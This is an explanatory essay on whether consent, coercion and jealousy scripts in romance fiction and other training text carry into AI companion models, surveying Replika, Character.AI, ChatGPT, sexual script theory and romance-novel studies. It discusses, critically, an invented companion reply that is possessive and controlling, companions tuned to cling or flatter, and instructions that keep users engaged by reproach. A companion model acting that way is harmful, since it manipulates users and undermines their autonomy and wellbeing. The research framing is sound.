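# Sexual scripts in training text and how AI companions treat their users

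## Companion models and the question about fiction

A companion model is a language model that someone uses as a romantic partner, friend or role-play character. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of text. The question about fiction is whether the patterns of consent, coercion and jealousy in popular love stories carry over from that text into how companion models treat their users.

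### Three kinds of companion

Definitions of a companion model differ. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines it by its persistent character and continuing relationship with the user, whereas a general assistant answers a question and the session ends. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) uses a narrower definition that includes only products designed to fill a human role such as friend, partner or therapist. It excludes general-purpose models because their financial incentives are different. That is reasonable in an article about business models, but it works less well for studying what AI models learn from stories, since a person can fall in love with ChatGPT too, and ChatGPT also learned to write from other people's text. A definition based on how people use the model includes three kinds of service.

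Replika is the clearest example of a dedicated companion app. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017, and adults use it for everyday conversation by text, voice or video. It also sends unprompted check-in messages, according to the software directory entry *Replika AI Companion*. Exact figures for its use are hard to find. Muldoon and Parke write only that services of this kind report millions of users.

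Character.AI is closer to a library, where users write characters, publish them and chat with those written by others. In October 2026 its chief executive, Colin Adams, told a bankruptcy court under oath that it had about 12 million monthly active users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that Adams did not say whether these figures date from before or after the company closed open-ended chats to users under 18, a process that began in October 2025 and took several months. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026), in a complaint against the company, had put the audience at over 20 million a month. The two figures may count different things, so they are weak evidence of a decline, and the sworn figure is safer to use. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million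 minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone, many of which may be dormant.

The company is also being sold. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced that it had entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its sale. On December 2 the company named the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered over $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer gets the AI models as well as the app, and adult users keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18 accounts are excluded. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will control most of the things that determine how a Character.AI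 companion talks.

ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people use as a partner. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that its app passed one billion monthly users in 2026 (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). That figure covers every use, so it doesn't show how many people want company from ChatGPT. One rough sign is the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which has over 75,000 members, most of them discussing companions that run on ChatGPT. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied that forum and found people building relationships on a product that OpenAI had intended for other purposes. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for adults who verified their age, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026.

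### What decides a companion's reply

Five layers decide what a companion says. Pretraining and post-training set the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it that determine its predictions. The company's instructions, the character description and the conversation so far are text, which the model reads before it answers. In symbols, the model computes

p_θ(reply | instructions, character description, conversation)

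which is the probability of each possible reply given the text in front of it. The θ stands for the parameters. They stay fixed until the company brings out an updated model, whereas everything to the right of the bar can differ from one chat to the next.

An invented exchange shows why the layers matter. A user tells a companion named Rowan, "I'm going out with friends tonight." Rowan answers, "Again? I thought tonight was ours. Who else will be there?" Any of the five layers could have produced this jealous answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which one did.

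During pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in a huge body of text from the words before it, and so to continue a passage the way similar passages usually continue. No one labels which characters in that text behave well. If many stories contain a lover who turns suspicious on hearing about a night out, a suspicious line becomes a likely continuation whenever a chat resembles one of those stories. People also describe jealous partners at length on advice forums, so a model could learn Rowan's line there even if it had never seen a romance.

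**Post-training.** A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor conversation partner. So the company trains it further on examples of good replies, then has people or other models score its replies and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. The effect on Rowan could go either way. Muldoon and Parke describe companions that developers have tuned to please and reassure, and a companion like that would probably say "have fun". But raters who reward affection may well reward "I'll miss you", which is close to "I thought tonight was ours". The training examples may also not have included an evening out, in which case the model may keep whatever it learned in pretraining. Post-training can produce a manner that the company did not plan. OpenAI described the persona of GPT-4o, the character that this earlier ChatGPT model presented, as "overly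 flattering or agreeable", and Lee and colleagues suggest that this may have drawn users into deeper attachments than the developers intended.

**The company's instructions.** The company usually gives the model instructions before the user's first message. It might tell the model to stay in character, show strong feelings or keep the conversation going. These instructions don't mention jealousy, but a model told to keep the user talking could do so by reproaching a user who is about to leave. Muldoon and Parke argue that companies have a motive to design for this kind of behavior, because a user who depends on the app is worth more as a source of data and revenue. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox, in which the firm profits from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. A company can also use its instructions to forbid possessive replies, and many services add separate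 filters that block certain content even if the model writes it.

The **character description** is the text that defines who Rowan is. Muldoon and Parke use Henry Shevlin's classification, which separates companions that imitate real people, companions with a fixed personality, and companions whose traits the user can set. ChatGPT supplies no romantic character, so users write their own into their standing instructions. Suppose Rowan's description reads "a possessive mafia boss who hates to share you". Then the jealous answer is what its writer asked for, and a cheerful "have fun" would be a malfunction.

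**The conversation so far.** Before each reply, the model takes in the earlier messages and any notes the app has saved about the user. The user may have written last week that a little jealousy is flattering. Or Rowan may have sulked about a work dinner on Tuesday and the user apologised, and the model is now continuing the pattern. The second possibility is more awkward, because one unlucky reply can grow into a habit that nobody wanted.

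The layers are hard to tell apart from the outside, but users notice when one of them changes. Lee and colleagues began their study after seeing the backlash in companion communities to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people who had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months, and interviewed 13. Participants found new models and new guardrails more disruptive to their relationships than the opinions of their friends, their online community or the wider public. They responded with what Lee and colleagues call steering strategies, such as rewriting their instructions or moving the companion to another company's model.

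This is decent evidence that the character description does not fully determine how a companion behaves. If it did, changing the underlying model would have no effect. But survey respondents are probably more attached to their AI partners than most users are. A company can also change its filters and instructions on the same day as the model, so the study cannot show which of these was responsible in any given case.

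### The relational default

The relational default is how a companion tends to treat the user when neither the user nor the company has specified it in the instructions, the description or the conversation. It is a tendency across many conversations, so a single reply cannot establish it. If you sent Rowan the same message a hundred times, each time in a new chat, with a description that gave only a name and an occupation, and eight of the replies were jealous, jealousy would be part of Rowan's default, at a rate of about 8%. If none of the replies were jealous after you removed the occupation, the occupation was causing the jealousy.

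Jealousy that a user requests is different from jealousy that a companion shows by default, even when the words are identical. The user who wrote the mafia boss character got what they asked for and can edit the description. A user who asked for a friendly companion and got the same reply has nothing in the description to remove, and may not recognise the reply as a fault, since people in love sometimes talk that way. Addressing requested jealousy means deciding what a service should let users request, while addressing default jealousy is up to whoever trains the model.

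In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, researchers describe some popular Character.AI characters that are possessive by design and others that users complain turn sexual too quickly.

One borderline case is a description that implies a trait without naming it. If a user writes only "mafia boss boyfriend", it is unclear whether they asked for jealousy. The model has to fill in the rest of the character, and a reader of the genre might say that jealousy is part of the role. It seems fairest to treat this as a partial request and to look for the model's default in plainer descriptions.

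A company that deliberately trains its companion to cling has specified that behavior, even if no written instruction mentions it. If the clinging is a by-product of rewarding affection, it is part of the default behavior. The two cases would look the same from outside the company, which is an argument for making companies disclose what they train for.

Lee and colleagues use "initiative" to mean the proactive steps a companion takes to deepen the relationship. Initiative can come from the company or from the model. Luka chose to have Replika send unprompted check-ins, but if one of them asks where the user has been all evening, that may be the model's own contribution. Users welcome some unrequested acts. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Reddit users in which men enjoyed "training" their Replikas into ideal girlfriends but still wanted a limited amount of spontaneity and sass. A companion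 that did only what its description spelled out would bore them. Rowan's reply is a problem because it tries to make the user account for an evening with friends, and because nobody chose it.

### The argument in five premises

Sociologists call a learned pattern of who does what, with whom and why in a romantic or sexual encounter a sexual script. The argument about fiction extends that idea from people to language models. In one version of it, persona selection, a model learns a great many characters from its training text and post-training picks one of them out to be the assistant or the companion. The argument has five premises:

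1. Popular fiction about love and sex shows regular patterns of consent, coercion and jealousy.
2. Such fiction is in the text on which companies train language models.
3. A romantic context calls those patterns up in a model.
4. The patterns survive post-training and appear in a companion's replies when nobody has requested them.
5. Changes to the training data or to the tuning can shift them.

The claim that fiction shapes the relational default requires all of the first four. Finding romance novels in a dataset, for instance, would not show that a model draws on them in a chat about an evening out. If one of the four fails and a companion is still jealous by default, the jealousy must have another source, such as the advice forums or a company's wish to keep people talking.

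The fifth premise is the practical one, and it is partly independent of the others. A company might train the jealousy out of Rowan without ever learning where it came from, so a successful repair would be little evidence about whether fiction caused it. Better evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether the love stories were in the data, and then telling each about the evening out. After a repair, the model should still write a scene with a jealous husband when a novelist asks for one.

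## Sexual scripts, consent and coercion

The American sociologists John Gagnon and William Simon developed sexual script theory at the Kinsey Institute in the late 1960s. In *Sexual Conduct* (1973), they argued that people learn sexual scripts much as they learn other social roles. They opposed the view, often shortened to "anatomy is destiny", that biology determines how men and women behave sexually.

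Gagnon and Simon argued mainly against Sigmund Freud and the biologist Alfred Kinsey. In CLAM's *The social dimension of sexuality*, an interview on a Brazilian research centre's website, Gagnon recalled that Freud and Kinsey took culture seriously but saw sexual life as a contest between a biological drive and a society trying to contain it. He and Simon denied that the drive came first. Time's *Sexuality*, a magazine report on one of their early articles, presented this as heresy against Freud. It reported their view that the sex drive is weak, that people can easily resist it, and that they have to learn sexual behavior.

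Some of their evidence came from interviews with lesbian women, which the Czech sociologist Martin Fafejta retells in *Sexuální scénáře v paradigmatické a postparadigmatické společnosti*. Several of the women had had a first relationship with another woman without any sexual contact. They had learned that sex means intercourse and that a man starts it, so it was not shame that stopped them but being unable to picture what two women would do. One had concluded that if God had meant women to make love, he would have made it clearer how. These recollections don't establish how common the problem was, but they are hard to reconcile with any theory that people know how to act on desire without learning it.

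### The three levels on a first date

Simon and Gagnon's *Sexual Scripts* (1986) divides scripts into three levels: cultural scenarios, interpersonal scripts and intrapsychic scripts. A first date shows how the levels fit together. Nadia and Paul have had dinner, Paul has walked Nadia home, and at her door they both stop talking.

The cultural scenario is the public version of the script, which both of them learned from films, novels, friends and parents before they met. In it, a pause at the door means a kiss, the man leans in, and the woman lets him or turns her cheek. According to Simon and Gagnon, cultural scenarios also cover what each person should feel, and they leave most people better prepared for their first sexual encounter than they realise.

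But no scenario covers exactly what Paul and Nadia should do at this door. Over dinner Paul mentioned that his last girlfriend found him pushy, and Nadia has to be up at five. So Paul says he had a good time and waits. Nadia notices, kisses him and says good night. This is an interpersonal script, the public scenario as two people adapt it to their own situation. Simon and Gagnon describe each person as partly an actor and partly a scriptwriter. They add that the other person needs to see only the "representation of appropriate feelings", so the scene works as long as Paul seems keen, whether or not he is.

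The intrapsychic script is the private one, which Nadia and Paul each use to manage their own desires. Nadia has imagined this kiss since Tuesday, though she imagined Paul being less polite. Paul mostly wanted somebody to want him, and he doesn't ask himself whether he wants Nadia until he is on the bus. Simon and Gagnon write that for nearly everyone, desire sometimes comes after the act.

Gagnon told CLAM that he and Simon began with the private script in each person's head and the public script between people, and extended the idea to culture later. He called the connection between what a person plans and what then happens "always contingent and imprecise". How much each level matters depends on the society. A cultural scenario and a few standard variations are enough to guide people when nearly everyone shares the same meanings, but couples have to work out more for themselves when meanings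 diverge. Simon and Gagnon thought that once people find a formula that works, few stray far from it.

### The traditional script and how far people follow it

Later researchers used the theory to describe the heterosexual script that most people in Western countries would recognise. *The Seduction Script* (Landgraf and von Treskow, 2017) describes a man who makes the visible first moves and speaks openly about what he wants, and a woman who encourages or discourages him and sets the limits. *He enjoys giving her pleasure* (Morrison, Masters and colleagues, 2015) reviews early studies of college students, which found much the same. Men's scripts contained more strategies for obtaining intercourse and women's contained more for avoiding it, and sexual experience raised a man's standing but lowered a woman's.

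The script also has an order, which Jackson and Scott (2007), in *Faking Like a Woman?*, call the "sexual sentence". Everything before intercourse counts as preparation for it, and the man's orgasm is the full stop. Fafejta cites a related idea from the psychologist Nicola Gavey and two colleagues, the "coital imperative", which is the assumption that only intercourse is real sex. An expected order matters for consent because a person who agrees to the first step can seem to have agreed to the rest.

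Fafejta describes research by Bertone and Ferrero Camoletto that separates a "predatory" script, in which sex is something an active man does to a passive woman, from a "respecting" one, in which he takes responsibility for her and does not force her into anything. The respecting script is gentler, but it still assumes that the man wants sex and the woman's role is to permit or refuse it, so nobody asks what she would like.

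Men can know a sexual script without liking it. Morrison and colleagues interviewed 26 men aged 18 to 25 and condensed their stories into 12 short scenarios. They then recruited 648 young men across the United States for an online survey, and 502 rated how desirable each scenario was for them, from 0 (very undesirable) to 4 (very desirable). Eight scenarios formed a statistical group describing a traditional script, in which men have strong sex drives, initiate sex, prefer it without commitment and judge women by a different standard. These averaged 1.38, on the undesirable side of neutral. Three scenarios about a woman who openly wants and enjoys sex averaged 2.75.

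This result is useful but tentative. The men answered advertisements on Facebook and Craigslist, and volunteers for sex research tend to have more liberal attitudes than other people. The traditional scenarios also contained more uncertainty and tension, so some men may have rejected them because they seemed stressful rather than because of the gender roles.

Many people seem to follow sexual scripts that they no longer prefer. In a study by Dworkin and O'Sullivan, cited by Morrison and colleagues, most of the community college men said they usually initiated sex in their relationships, but over half wanted initiation to be equal. They may keep to the script partly because traditional moves are easy to read, which Landgraf and von Treskow suggest is why those moves persist, especially on first dates. Paul might lean in for a kiss at the door because Nadia will know what it means, even if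 he doesn't believe that men should go first.

### Objections to the theory

People can depart from sexual scripts, although the word "script" suggests that they recite their lines. Simon and Gagnon wrote that cultural scenarios are "rarely entirely predictive of actual behavior" because they are too general to fit every case. Jackson and Scott similarly wrote that scripts are "played with, not simply played out". The survey of young men supports this view, since men who only recited the traditional script would presumably have rated it higher.

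This answer makes the theory hard to falsify, because it can account for anything Paul does. If he leans in, he has followed the cultural scenario. If he waits, he has improvised on it, and if he goes home without a kiss, his private script must have been different. Fafejta calls the theory an open concept that researchers can fill with different contents, and he quotes a later statement by Simon and Gagnon that they never meant to build a complete theory of sexuality, only to provide concepts for studying particular patterns of behavior. That is a fair defence of a vocabulary, but a vocabulary doesn't explain anything by itself. The testable claims are the narrower ones that researchers state with it, such as that young men want what the traditional script offers them, and the survey gave that claim little support.

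Power is a more serious gap. The risks of rewriting a role can be very unequal, even if Nadia and Paul are each free in theory to rewrite their own. For instance, Paul might risk an awkward bus ride while Nadia risks her reputation or her safety. Stevi Jackson, reviewing *The Male in the Head*, a British study of young women by Janet Holland and three colleagues, reports that heterosexual practices still denied the women the status of sexual subjects, meaning people with desires of their own.

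Simon and Gagnon had similarly remarked that women have rarely come into sexual roles because of their own interest in pleasure, and they counted this as part of the history of sexism. Jackson and Scott keep script theory but place sexual encounters within wider inequalities between men and women, such as how work is divided. This seems the right way to fix the theory, although the explanation of who holds power, and why, then comes from outside it.

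In *Reformulating Sexual Script Theory*, Frith and Kitzinger (2001) questioned the evidence for sexual scripts, much of which comes from people telling researchers about their sex lives. People have reasons to describe their experiences in particular ways. Frith and Kitzinger studied focus groups in which young women discussed refusing unwanted sex. The women referred to familiar stages, appealed to common knowledge, built agreement by taking up each other's points, discussed hypothetical cases and gave examples of what people typically say. This made the encounters sound scripted and the difficulty of saying no sound normal, so nobody could hold a speaker responsible for finding it hard to refuse. An account that sounds scripted may therefore be better evidence of how people justify an encounter than of what happened in it.

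A related criticism is that the approach focuses too much on what goes on in people's heads. In *Towards a Practice Theoretic Approach to Understanding Sexuality*, Jackson and Scott (2014) accepted some of this criticism and tried to give the body a larger place.

### Consent, wantedness, coercion and possessiveness

Script theory describes what people expect of each other, but judging how they treat each other takes four more terms. Consent is agreement to a sexual act that is given freely and can be withdrawn. Wantedness is whether a person desires the act. Coercion is getting agreement or compliance by using force, threats, pressure or the other person's dependence. Possessiveness is treating a partner's time, attention or contacts as one's own to control, and it often shows as jealousy.

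A person can consent to sex without wanting it, or want it without consenting, because agreeing is an act and wanting is a feeling. A partner can hear a yes, but desire belongs to the intrapsychic level. Simon and Gagnon give "Did you really want it?" as an example of a question about an experience that a person can rarely convey fully to someone else.

Suppose that Paul is also Nadia's manager, and that at the door he mentions he will be deciding on contracts on Friday. She has wanted him for months, and she says yes. She wanted the sex but did not freely agree to it, because she might have lost her job if she refused. Under these definitions, if she would have said yes anyway, the threat did not cause her to agree, and Paul has strictly speaking only attempted coercion. She still has not consented, because consent depends on whether she could safely have refused.

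The reverse case is more common in long relationships. Two years later Nadia is tired and would rather read, but Paul is keen and she is fond of him, so she agrees. If he would have cheerfully accepted a no, she has consented to sex she didn't much want, and he hasn't wronged her. Simon and Gagnon note that people usually put a continuing relationship ahead of their immediate desires, so a definition that counted every unwanted act as coerced would include many ordinary acts of kindness. But if Paul didn't speak to her for two days the last time she said no, she is agreeing under pressure, to avoid being punished again.

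Persistence after a refusal is harder to classify, since "pressure" is a matter of degree. If Nadia says "not tonight" and Paul asks again the following Saturday, that is an ordinary invitation, but if he asks five more times at the door and she gives in to end the conversation, he has worn her down. No set number of requests separates the two cases, so it is more useful to ask whether he treats her no as an answer or as a stage to get past. The traditional script makes it easier to see her no as a stage, because it expects men to pursue and women to hold back, so a real refusal looks the same as a scripted one.

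Landgraf and von Treskow build their argument on this ambiguity. They describe an "uncertainty phase" that runs from the first sign of mutual interest to the last sign of whether sex will happen. Uncertainty lets both people back out without an open rejection, but it can also help hide the intentions of someone who means to go ahead regardless. They use the fountain scene in *La dolce vita* as an example. Marcello pursues Sylvia through the water, she closes her eyes for a kiss, and he takes her hand and walks her back to her hotel. The chase is safe on screen because the director has already decided how it ends. Landgraf and von Treskow offer the link between ambiguity and coercion as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but it gives little indication of how often ambiguity leads to coercion.

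Gavey went further in *Just Sex? The Cultural Scaffolding of Rape* (2005), arguing that everyday ideas about heterosexual sex (men need it and push for it, women go along with it, and it isn't complete without intercourse) act as scaffolding for rape. They make a forced encounter resemble an ordinary one closely enough that a man can think of it as seduction, and a woman may struggle to say what was wrong with it. Her argument requires only that these ideas make coercion easier to commit and harder to recognise. It doesn't have to explain why one man coerces and another doesn't, when most men who hold these ideas do not rape anyone. By the same reasoning, popular fiction could be part of the scaffolding without any single book teaching a reader to coerce. This is one reason to look at the romance novels whose scripts Ménard and Cabrera counted, and at the fan fiction that its writers label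 "dubcon", for dubious consent.

Jealousy presented as proof of love raises a different problem, because there may be no sexual act to consent to. If Paul says, "I felt jealous when you had lunch with your ex," he is reporting a feeling, and Nadia can decide how to respond. If he says, "If you loved me, you wouldn't go," he is using the feeling to try to control whom she sees. Only the second statement is possessive, since the definition concerns control, not emotion. An agreement to be exclusive also limits whom a partner may see, but both people made it and either can reopen it. The companion's reply in the earlier example, "Again? I thought tonight was ours. Who else will be there?", is possessive because it lays claim to the evening and asks for an account of who will be there.

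### How much of this applies to a language model

Cultural scenarios carry over best to a language model because so many of them exist as text, though Gagnon also found scripts in architecture, traffic rest stops and golf courses. The model learns the part that people wrote down, and people write down what makes a story. A novelist gets more of a scene from a lover who sulks about a night out than from one who says "have fun." Stories may also preserve a public script that many people no longer want for themselves, as the men surveyed by Morrison and colleagues mostly did not. So a model could pick up a more traditional script than its users prefer.

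Frith and Kitzinger's objection is much weaker when applied to models. Talk that makes an encounter sound scripted is a problem for a psychologist who wants to know what happened between two people. But a model is trained on that talk, so if writers exaggerate how scripted romance is, the model learns from the exaggerated version.

Researchers can observe interpersonal scripts directly in a chat log by recording who first turns the conversation romantic, what the companion writes after the user says no, and whether it answers a third refusal differently from the first. Simon and Gagnon required only a representation of appropriate feelings at this level, which a companion can supply without anyone having settled whether it feels anything. The user and the companion are still in different positions, since only the user has friends waiting in the example of the evening out.

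For measurement, a separate tradition in psychology offers a closer fit. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used "script" in 1977 for the remembered order of events in a familiar activity, such as going to the dentist. As Morrison and colleagues explain it, people with such a script believe that one event makes a particular next event more or less likely. In symbols, this is

P(next event | events so far)

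which has the same form as the probability that a language model computes for a reply. The units differ, since a model predicts words and an event may take many of them, but a researcher can sort replies into events and count. Let R be a reply that reproaches the user. The comparison to make is

P(R | user announces an evening with friends) − P(R | user announces a dentist's appointment)

If the difference is large across many fresh chats with a plain character description, the model has something that works like a script for evenings out. If the difference is near zero and both probabilities are high, the companion is reproachful in general.

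An intrapsychic script has no agreed counterpart in a model. Possible counterparts include the parameters, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer, and patterns of activity inside the network that make jealous sentences more likely. Each helps to produce the reply, as private scripts do in people. But an intrapsychic script is a way of managing one's own desires, and whether a model has any is disputed. The companion's own words can't settle the dispute. Even between people, Jackson and Scott warn against deducing what someone feels from what they show. They cite interviews by Roberts and colleagues in which most of the women had at some time faked an orgasm, while few of the men thought a partner had ever done so with them.

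The analogy therefore supports a claim such as "after a refusal, this companion asks again in 30% of chats, and lovers in popular novels often do the same". It does not show that the companion wants the user to give in, or that the novels caused the behavior. Simon and Gagnon did not think a cultural scenario could predict behavior even in people who had grown up with it, and a model's replies come from training and instructions that no human lover has had.

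Script theory applies to the user directly rather than by analogy, since the user, unlike the model, has scripts at all three levels. Someone who reads "I thought tonight was ours" every time they make plans may come to expect it from a partner, or to find it flattering.

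## What romance novels show about consent, coercion and jealousy

Quantitative research on romance novels has examined the order of events in sex scenes more carefully than it has examined coercion or jealousy. In *Whatever the approach, Tab B still fits into Slot A* (2011), Ménard and Cabrera checked how closely the sex scenes in 20 novels followed the traditional sexual script. In *Note from the Field*, Ménard later explained the study's design and replied to romance scholars and fans who had criticised it.

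### Twenty prize-winning novels

The 20 books were the most recent winners of the RITA award for best contemporary single-title romance, which the Romance Writers of America, a trade association, gave each year. A contemporary romance is set in the period when it was written. A single title is published outside branded series such as Harlequin's, which often have rules about sexual content. Both researchers read every book, filled in a four-page form for each sex scene and met often to settle disagreements. Their final sample had 46 scenes and 44 characters from novels published between 1989 and 2009.

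The researchers had predicted that couples would move from kissing to touching, then to manual or oral sex, and then to intercourse. This order held in 90% of the scenes. It also held across the whole book in 77% of the novels, with a couple's earlier encounters stopping at earlier steps. Of the heroines, 86% were young, attractive, white, heterosexual and single, as were 77% of the heroes. About two thirds of the scenes took place somewhere private, such as a bedroom, and 72% took place in the evening or at night. Only 17% included flowers, candles or lingerie, which surprised them.

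Of the 46 scenes, the man started the encounter in 25 (54%), the woman in 15 (33%), and both together in 6 (13%). If men and women were equally likely to go first, a gap at least as large as 25 to 15 would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that heroes usually take the lead. *Reading Romance Fiction* (Shoemaker, 2026), a master's thesis on romance readers, overstates the finding. It cites this study and an earlier one for the statement that women in romance novels rarely initiate sex, but women did so in a third of the scenes here.

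Ménard and Cabrera also compared the novels from 1989 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2009. The only statistically significant difference was in contraception, which characters used in 18% of the earlier scenes and 58% of the later ones. The comparison could have missed other changes because the samples were small. Those percentages fit 4 of 22 earlier scenes and 14 of 24 later ones, and with groups that size, a test will often miss changes of less than about 40 percentage points. If men had started 65% of the earlier encounters and 45% of the later ones, the researchers would probably not have detected the difference.

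Ménard acknowledges the study's limits. The two researchers expected more than 100 scenes and found fewer than half that. They had no grant, and some of the older books were out of print. They had wanted to use bestsellers, but nobody keeps a list of the best-selling romances of all time, and they would have had to research thousands of titles to sort the *New York Times* lists by genre. Prize winners were at least clearly romances and easy to compare from year to year. Ménard compares this to studying popular films through Oscar winners, and concedes that the article should have said "RITA award-winning contemporary single-title romance novels" instead of "romance novels".

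Ménard defends the small sample by arguing that so many scenes followed the script that more books of the same kind would have added little. This argument holds for the order of events, which followed the script in 90% of scenes, but not for who goes first.

The study measured how closely scenes followed a sexual script, not whether they involved coercion. In one hypothetical scene, the hero kisses the heroine and she pulls him indoors. In another, he kisses her, ignores her "no" and carries on. The two scenes would score the same on who went first and on the order of the acts, because in both the man goes first and the acts come in the expected order.

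### Forced seduction from the 1970s to the 1990s

According to Jezebel's *The Sweet, Savage Sexual Revolution That Set the Romance Novel Free*, Kathleen Woodiwiss's *The Flame and the Flower* (1972) is widely considered the first sexually explicit romance novel, and it gave rise to the term "bodice ripper". It also helped establish the plot that Klugman (2017), in *They Are Like Printing Money*, calls "rape and forgive". The hero forces himself on the heroine, she gradually reforms him, and by the end they are in love and roughly equal. Others call the first part of this plot "forced seduction". Klugman, who wrote this industry report as a student at Duke University, says the plot rose in the 1970s, declined in the 1990s, and survives mainly in historical romances and in those about bondage and domination.

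Writers seem to have learned the plot partly from one another. Judith McNaught's historical romance *Whitney, My Love* contains a rape by the hero. *Dynamic Masculinities in Historical Romance* recounts a 1999 interview in which McNaught said she had been reading Woodiwiss and Rosemary Rogers, the writer of *Sweet Savage Love*, and modelled the hero on theirs for lack of other examples. This is one novelist's recollection, but it is a clear case of a cultural scenario, the public version of a script, passing from book to book without anyone deliberately endorsing it.

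Rape plots also appeared outside historical romance. Penny Jordan wrote 187 novels for the British publisher Mills & Boon, starting in 1981, most of them in its Modern Romance line. *Do you think I haven’t paid for what I did?* (2023) examines rape as a recurring device in those books, though the figure of 187 includes novels without it. For the period as a whole, Klugman can name a dozen famous examples, which shows that the plot was popular but not whether it appeared in a tenth of romances or in half of them.

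Klugman's report suggests that many women wanted to read these novels because explicit sex in print was new and forbidden, so buying the book felt like rebellion even when the heroine had no say. *Post-Trump masculinity in popular romance novels* (Kluger, 2024) summarises another explanation, from the romance scholar Jayashree Kamblé. Kamblé argues that the "alpha hero", who is physically overpowering and sexually aggressive, answered anxieties about marriage as gay men became more visible in the 1960s and 1970s. A gentler hero followed in the 1980s, when the AIDS crisis brought gay people more sympathy. The dates fit this account, but they also fit the growth of campaigns against rape, and no one has found a way to test one explanation against the other.

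Romance writers were themselves divided. Book Riot, drawing on Carol Thurston's history of the genre, describes a debate at the 1985 Romance Writers of America conference about "what rape really is". The debate grew so heated that many participants walked out. By the 1990s, discussions of consent had become common in the genre.

### What readers wanted in 1980 and 2016

In 1980 the scholar Janice Radway studied a group of devoted romance readers in a town she called Smithton. Their favourite novel was *The Flame and the Flower*. They objected to promiscuity and said they didn't want explicit description. They liked seeing a hard, aggressive man turn out to be capable of tenderness. A 2016 repeat of Radway's study surveyed 65 women at a romance convention in San Francisco, interviewed 12 of them, and analysed 42 novels they named as favourites.

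The treatment of sex had changed a great deal. The 2016 readers wanted novels to depict it, and in 22 of their 42 favourites the heroine had a sexual life or desires of her own outside love. But the emotional plot had hardly changed, and in 30 of the 42 the heroine still had to make an unfeeling man feel something.

The 2016 analysis also comes closer than most to counting force. The hero physically dominated the heroine in 27 of the 42 novels, somebody threatened her with sexual violence in 18, and the man led aggressive sex in 12. These figures don't measure coercion, because a heroine may have asked for rough sex, and the threat may come from a villain whom the hero then beats up. A single researcher did the coding. The comparison gives no matching figures for the 1980 favourites, so it cannot show whether force became rarer.

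### Heroes after 2016

Some authors changed their heroes on purpose. In November 2016, three weeks before the manuscript was due, Sarah MacLean completely rewrote *The Day of the Duchess* after realising that its hero would have voted for Donald Trump. The book came out before the #MeToo hashtag spread in October 2017, so the hashtag did not prompt the rewrite.

Kluger compares that novel and a 2019 one by Tessa Dare with earlier books by the same two authors, all set in an imagined Regency or 1830s England. Bram, the hero of Dare's *A Night to Surrender* (2011), kisses and touches the heroine without waiting for her agreement and sometimes keeps hold of her when she resists, though he asks several times before they have intercourse. Bourne, in MacLean's *A Rogue by Any Other Name* (2012), abducts Penelope and tears her clothes so that her father will insist on a wedding. But he doesn't kiss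 her until she asks him to.

Bourne coerces Penelope into marriage but then waits for her permission to kiss her. A researcher who coded only the sex scenes might record a fairly considerate hero and miss the coercion, which happens elsewhere in the plot.

Haven, the hero of the rewritten 2017 novel, wants his estranged wife back. He eventually arranges a tied vote in Parliament on her petition for divorce and casts the deciding vote in her favor. This leaves her free to choose him, which she does a few hours later. Kluger concludes that heroes became less forceful and more concerned with enthusiastic consent, but allows that this may be a passing trend. The four novels are good evidence that some writers deliberately revised the script, but weak evidence about other writers, because Kluger chose two authors who are open about their politics.

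*Consent capital* (Niebling, 2025) covers a broader sample of 34 books from eight series of romantasy, a blend of romance and fantasy, published between 2011 and 2025. Niebling picked series that had sold well and had a following on BookTok, the part of TikTok where people discuss books. Consent was a central theme in all eight series, and all of them favored consensual relationships. Their heroes seem dark, brooding and aggressive at first, but this turns out to be a front, usually put up by men who have suffered violence or lost control over their own lives. Niebling used close reading, so the study has no counts of scenes that contain a request, a refusal or a hero who ignores a refusal.

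Close readers disagree about Sarah J. Maas's *A Court of Thorns and Roses* series. In the first novel, the heroine, Feyre, falls in love with Tamlin, a faerie lord. In the sequel, he surrounds her with guards and stops her from leaving the grounds, and she eventually leaves him for Rhysand, who gives her more choice. Speese (2024), in *Came for the Smut, Stayed by Consent*, argues that the series helps young women unlearn harmful scripts by showing them what an abusive relationship looks like from the inside. Little (2025) examines first kisses in the first novel and in Victoria Aveyard's *Red Queen*, and finds that both books play down unequal power and neglect active, informed consent.

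Both could be right, because Speese follows a relationship over several volumes while Little examines particular scenes. Speese also acknowledges that Rhysand manipulates Feyre and restricts her choices early on. A scene that makes behavior exciting still reads that way, even if a later book presents the behavior as wrong.

Dark romance novels often pair the heroine with a frightening or criminal hero and may include sex without consent. Niebling left them out of the study but noted that BookTok bestsellers such as H. D. Carlton's *Haunting Adeline* (2021) mark a return of forced seduction. Still, Hernandez (2024) found more verbal consent in dark romances than in contemporary ones. For *Exploring Consent*, a master's paper in publishing, Hernandez counted consent phrases in both and noted who spoke them and in what situation.

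Hernandez's explanation is that contemporary romance follows the dominant sexual script, in which agreement can go unspoken, while dark romance has no such script to rely on. Another possibility is that writers spell consent out when the reader has reason to doubt it, and leave it unspoken when a couple has long been dating happily. A spoken "yes" can also be coerced, as when a hero locks the door and demands to hear it. Dark romance could therefore contain both more talk of consent and more coercion, and a search for consent phrases would find only the talk.

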